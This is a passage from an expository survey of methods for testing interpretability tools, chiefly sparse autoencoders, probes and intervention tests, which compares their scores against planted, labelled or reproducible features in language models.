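| None | Later layers ignore the code, or other codes compensate |
| 200 megawatts for 5 degrees but 900 for 10 | The larger change takes the code outside its usual range |

Changing other codes by amounts typical of them provides a baseline, as the random directions did in Jiang's experiments.

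Passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses a variable, as Sutter and colleagues demonstrate in *Parasite Features* with the extra gender neuron. Its value, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". Suppose that another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 for each. An intervention that replaces the man's value of g + n, −1.5, with the woman's, 0.5, while holding n − g fixed, raises g and n by 1 each. This makes n positive, so the verb becomes plural. The experiment suggests that feminine subjects cause the model to use plural verbs, even though it uses a singular verb after "the woman".

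They found such *parasite features* in real models with maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, one of them looked like the carried 1 in two-digit addition, and changing it altered the tens digit as expected. But deleting the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They also moved the codes to points all over the plane of these two directions and recorded the answers, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the answer changed by 10 along the other. For subject-verb number agreement, which is a real feature, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced their own outputs.

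The test in degrees is less vulnerable to this error. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the interventions succeed, so training could match an unrelated variable to a direction that affects the output. In the electricity network, the researcher fits the line to thermometer readings before looking at any forecasts, and a single code leaves no direction to choose. Fitting a linear probe to thousands of codes does select a direction, which may happen to overlap with one that affects the output for other reasons.

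Even an exact result of 200 megawatts would not identify the variable. If the code tracked how warm the air feels instead of its temperature, adding 0.5 would change the forecast by the same amount, because the later layers would receive the same number. Distinguishing the two requires changing the inputs instead of the code, by comparing days with the same temperature but different humidity.

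## What scores on known variables say about interpreting language models

Most of what a language model represents has no reference variable to correlate its codes with. Anyone can check the electricity network against a thermometer, and language models also represent some quantities that people have measured, such as dates and places, but no instrument measures sarcasm or whether a character in a story is lying. Researchers work around this by planting known variables in artificial data, labelling a few concepts in text, or checking whether separate training runs find the same variables.

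### Sparse autoencoders

Much of this testing concerns *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs), a popular tool for finding variables without naming them in advance. A single code in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, this happens because the model represents more concepts than it has codes. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction in the space of codes, and the directions overlap. The overlap causes little interference when few concepts are active at once.

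An SAE is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a layer's codes x into a much longer list of numbers z₁, z₂, …, called features, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the codes as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b,

where dⱼ is the direction for feature j and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error while keeping the number of nonzero features low.

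As with the voices in ICA, the data can determine the features at best up to order and scale. The usual score is a version of the MCC that compares directions, using absolute cosines instead of correlations. Shift is not a problem here, because a value of zero always means the feature is absent.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem giving conditions under which this best case is attainable. Suppose every x is an exact sum of at most k of the d directions, and no two different sums of that kind give the same x. Then a suitable set of k × C(d, k)² samples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of d, determines the directions up to order and scale. For 16,384 features with only two active at a time, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁶ samples, far more than the 500 million tokens on which Song and colleagues trained SAEs of that size. The theorem helps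 explain why sparsity is useful, but it provides no guarantee for an SAE of realistic size.

### Planted features

With artificial data, the researcher chooses the true directions and can compare them with the learned ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of SAE on this data, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

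When all the true features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest features for every input, recovered 99.9%. In a second test, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as in real text. All four kinds explained 71% of the variance in that test, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9%.

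The recovered features were almost all among the most common. If they were exactly the most common 7 to 9%, they would account for 50 to 59% of all feature activations, and the 43% that TopK recovered would account for nearly 99%. These SAEs therefore did better than the share of recovered features suggests, unless the goal is to find a rare feature, such as one for deception.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and made them more lifelike. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The SAEs had 4,096 features, on the assumption that a real SAE is always smaller than the number of concepts in the model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each learned feature as a detector of its closest true one, using F1, which falls with both false alarms and misses.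 The best kind of SAE, called Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the information was there and the SAEs had missed some of it. Another kind, matching pursuit, reconstructed the data best but had poor F1 and MCC scores. (The benchmark's MCC divides by the smaller number of features, so the 12,288 true features that have no partner don't lower it.)

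Planted features can also expose a bad measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on real language models. One of its measures is how well an SAE helps remove a spurious association, such as one between doctors and men. At some settings, this measure correlated negatively with the true quality of SAEs trained on planted features.

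### Whether results on planted features carry over

The argument for planted features, which is mostly right, is that a method can be shown to be wrong only where someone knows the right answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Its data are built to satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs, so a method that fails there has little hope on a real model. Chanin's audit also found faults in measures without using planted features. On a real model, scores on the spurious-association measure and one other got worse as the SAEs trained, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

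The argument against applying these scores to language models is that the test's designer has to choose how many features to plant, how much they overlap and how often they occur together, and nobody knows these numbers for a language model. Random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n, so 19 other active features of similar strength in 100 dimensions produce interference of about √(19/100), or 0.44 times the feature's own strength. In SynthSAEBench, with about 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.21. A method could fail the 100-dimensional test only because the features were so crowded.

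Korznikov and colleagues reply that their features are independent, and that realistic correlations would only make the problem harder. That may be true of random directions, but a trained network has to read its own features, so training may place features that occur together further apart than random directions would be. A method's failure on planted data therefore counts against it only if the planted data are at least as easy as the real data.

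Some evidence suggests that results carry over to language models. As on the benchmark with planted features, Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, and labelled probes beat SAEs on real models. However, researchers knew of both patterns before the benchmark existed. The evidence would be more convincing if the benchmark predicted a pattern that nobody had yet seen in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves warn of "unknown unknowns" and recommend using planted features alongside tests on real models.

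### Labelled concepts

Labelling a few concepts in text lets researchers study a real language model and still have some known variables for comparison. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* used such labels to test a method that has a proof of identifiability. The method analyses the difference between the codes for two texts, rather than the codes for one. The texts may differ in several concepts, and researchers don't need to specify which.

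Suppose some pairs differ only in language, some only in gender and some in both. If each concept has its own feature, pairs with a single change need only one nonzero feature, whereas if both features mix the two concepts, every pair needs two. The sparsest solution therefore separates the concepts, provided they don't always change together and the model stores them linearly. The table gives MCC scores on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Gemma Scope is a public collection of ordinary SAEs, and the probe had access to the labels.

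| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that change language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The large advantage is on the correlated word pairs, which the researchers constructed to test that case. The gain on refusal is 0.01, well within the variation between runs. The MCC also did not reliably predict the accuracy of *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to the codes to change the model's output. Giving the autoencoder more features than there were changing concepts lowered its MCC substantially but made its steering more accurate.

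In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied steering with several concepts at once. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly two of the labels were correlated. Probes trained on the labels scored clearly higher on MCC than SAEs until the correlation reached 0.9. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, which suggests that steering with one feature should not affect the other concepts. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

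They then steered the best feature for each concept and measured *selectivity*, the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on all the others. For the six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.67. The labels have 11 possible values, so there are seven to nine others to disturb. At a selectivity of 0.25, a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect. The effect of steering two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Features can therefore act independently of one another and still change the wrong concepts. However, they measured selectivity with each feature set to five times its largest normal value, and smaller changes might have had fewer side effects.

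Korznikov and colleagues tested how much an SAE's score on real text depends on what it has learned. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, called "soft-frozen", they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones. In one comparison, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and they were as good at editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan.

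The soft-frozen SAEs could still learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves room for a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 in any perpendicular direction. By comparison, a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.02 with a given feature. The fully frozen decoder is a better test, and it did worse. It explained 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on editing facts, compared with 0.73 for a trained SAE. But when a probe could use only the single best feature for each concept, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE. An encoder with fixed random weights scored 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. Because the probe can choose from 73,728 features, its score needs to be reported with a random baseline like this one.

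### Agreement between training runs

Measuring agreement between runs requires no labels. Song and colleagues train the same SAE several times from different random starting weights and compute the MCC between the resulting sets of directions. They argue that researchers should report this score routinely, since it is hard to build on an explanation of a feature that disappears in the next run. To test whether the score can also substitute for agreement with the true features, they compute both on planted features, using TopK SAEs.

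| True features | Learned features | MCC with the truth | MCC between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, an ordinary SAE with a penalty on its features scored 0.63 against the true variables. The data had only eight dimensions, and 16 random directions would score about 0.6 on it, so the SAE did little better than chance.

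Song and colleagues attribute the gap in the second row to spare capacity. Several learned directions can match one true feature about equally well, and different runs learn different ones. The two scores also average over different features, since the MCC with the truth counts only the 80 learned features matched to a true one, while the MCC between runs counts all 160. If the 80 matched features averaged 0.95 between runs and the other 80 averaged 0.59, the MCC between runs would be 0.77.

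In all three rows, agreement between runs is no higher than agreement with the truth, and Song and colleagues describe it as a practical lower bound. The bound can't hold in general, because runs can share a mistake, as the electricity networks did when they all learned how warm the air feels. Sparsity can cause such a mistake. Suppose two concepts with perpendicular directions always occur together and with equal strength. The sparsest solution is one feature for their sum, and every run will find it. The MCC between runs is then 1, but the feature's cosine with each true direction is only 0.71. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a milder version of this problem, in which SAEs merge correlated features because doing so improves reconstruction.

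Disagreement between two runs doesn't prove that either is wrong. If a concept occupies a plane, as wind direction does when a network stores its sine and cosine, any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane describes it equally well. Two runs can therefore find the same plane but return different axes, which lowers the MCC between them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites a similar geometric argument that separate runs should be expected to return different features.

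How well real SAEs agree across training runs depends heavily on their size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-feature SAE five times, and on average 93.3% of the features had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The same paper cites a figure of about 30% for large SAEs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that the figure is often below 50%. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match fell from 91.8% in an SAE with 512 features to 54.5% in one with 32,768. The number of matched features still rose from 470 to 17,856, so the larger SAE found far more reproducible features, along with many that had no match.

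Song and colleagues reached an MCC of about 0.80 between runs on the small language model Pythia-160M, where chance would give roughly 0.15. Common features were more stable than rare ones. Features active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for those active more than 26,700 times. Pairs with higher cosines were also closer in meaning. When a language model rated the similarity of the features' descriptions from 1 to 10, the closest pairs averaged 8.3 and the most distant averaged 1.7.

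### Which variables count as the truth

Even with planted or labelled variables, someone has to decide what belongs on the list. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an electrical circuit. Current I flows through a resistor with resistance R at temperature T, and the voltage is V. People can measure all four, but two laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀ and α describes the material. Only two of the four variables can vary freely. With R₀ = 100 ohms at 20 °C and α = 0.004 per degree, a temperature of 45 °C gives a resistance of 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes then gives 22 volts.

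A model that keeps only T and I loses no information, because T and I determine R and V. But an MCC that divides by the number of reference variables would be 0.5, because two of the four variables have no code of their own. Regression gives higher scores. A linear fit on T and I predicts R perfectly, and it predicts V with an R² of 0.997 if the temperature ranges from 20 to 70 °C and the current from 0.1 to 0.3 amperes. The fit for V is this good because the resistance changes by only 20%. If the current alternated around zero and the resistance varied uniformly between almost zero and twice its mean, the R² for V would drop to 0.75, even though T and I would still determine V.

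T and I are not the only valid choice. Any two of the four variables determine the others, except for T and R, which determine each other but not the current. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on what the representation is for, and that it can't be determined from the representation alone. Language has many such cases. For example, a person's age, their year of birth and the year a text was written are all reasonable labels, and any two determine the third to within a year. A researcher who labels ages may find no code for age in a model that stores the two years, and could wrongly conclude that the model has no information about age.

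A sensible precaution is to write down the known relations between the reference variables before computing a score, and to check whether the codes determine all the variables. An intervention test can then show which variables the later layers use.

### Concepts that have an order but no unit

Some concepts have no natural unit. People can rank five emails by politeness, but the gap between the first and second has no size to compare with the gap between the fourth and fifth. Stevens called this an ordinal scale. Any increasing function of the ranking is as good as the ranking itself, so the harmless transformations include far more than changes of scale and shift.

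Suppose the politeness grades are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a code takes the corresponding values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The Pearson correlation is 0.93, but it would be 1 if the graders had numbered the same categories 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. A rank correlation is the better test because it is 1 in both cases, and the difference in Pearson correlation comes from the numbering convention rather than the model.

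Rank correlation can understate agreement when there are few grades. If a code puts three equally large groups of texts in the right order but gives every text a different value, its Spearman correlation with the grades is only 0.94, because the grades contain ties. The share of correctly ordered pairs, counting only pairs with different grades, would be 1.

Mueller and colleagues treat sentiment, which can be negative, neutral or positive, as three yes-or-no variables and average the correlations. This makes sense if the model has a separate detector for each value. A single feature with the values −1, 0 and 1 would score badly. With equally common labels, its absolute correlation is 0.87 with "negative", 0 with "neutral" and 0.87 with "positive", for an average of 0.58, even though the sentiment of every sentence can be read from it.

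### Whether people find the representation easier to understand

Only experiments with people can test whether a high score against known variables means that people could understand the representation, though it is often taken as a sign that they could. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews some early experiments of this kind on word vectors, the lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to words. In the *word intrusion* task, a participant sees several words with high values on the same code and one word that doesn't belong, and has to pick out the intruder.

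Murphy and colleagues found in 2012 that precision on such a task was 46% for ordinary word vectors and 92% for a sparse version with no negative values. Yet the two versions predicted people's behaviour and brain scans about equally well. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues reported a smaller gain from sparse codes, from 57% to 71%. The first result shows that two representations can be about equally useful for prediction but differ greatly in how easily a person can make sense of a single code. Scores that ignore how information is divided among the codes, such as R², can miss this difference.

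Word intrusion tests whether a code has a recognisable theme, but people can recognise a theme without understanding what the code does. In 2021, Ross and colleagues proposed a more demanding task called *interactive reconstruction*. Participants adjust a generative model's codes with sliders until its output matches a target, so they have to work out what each code changes. On artificial data with known variables, their performance distinguished mixed from unmixed representations more reliably than earlier tests did. This is direct evidence that separating the true variables helps people, at least when there are few enough codes to give each one a slider, which isn't the case for an SAE with 73,728 features.

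For SAEs, researchers now often use a language model in place of the participants. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. Korznikov and colleagues found that these predictions had an average accuracy of 0.90 for a trained SAE and 0.88 for a soft-frozen one. They take this as evidence that a feature can be easy to describe without being one the model really has. Likewise, in the electricity network, "high in summer" would be a clear and accurate description of a code that follows the season and not the temperature.
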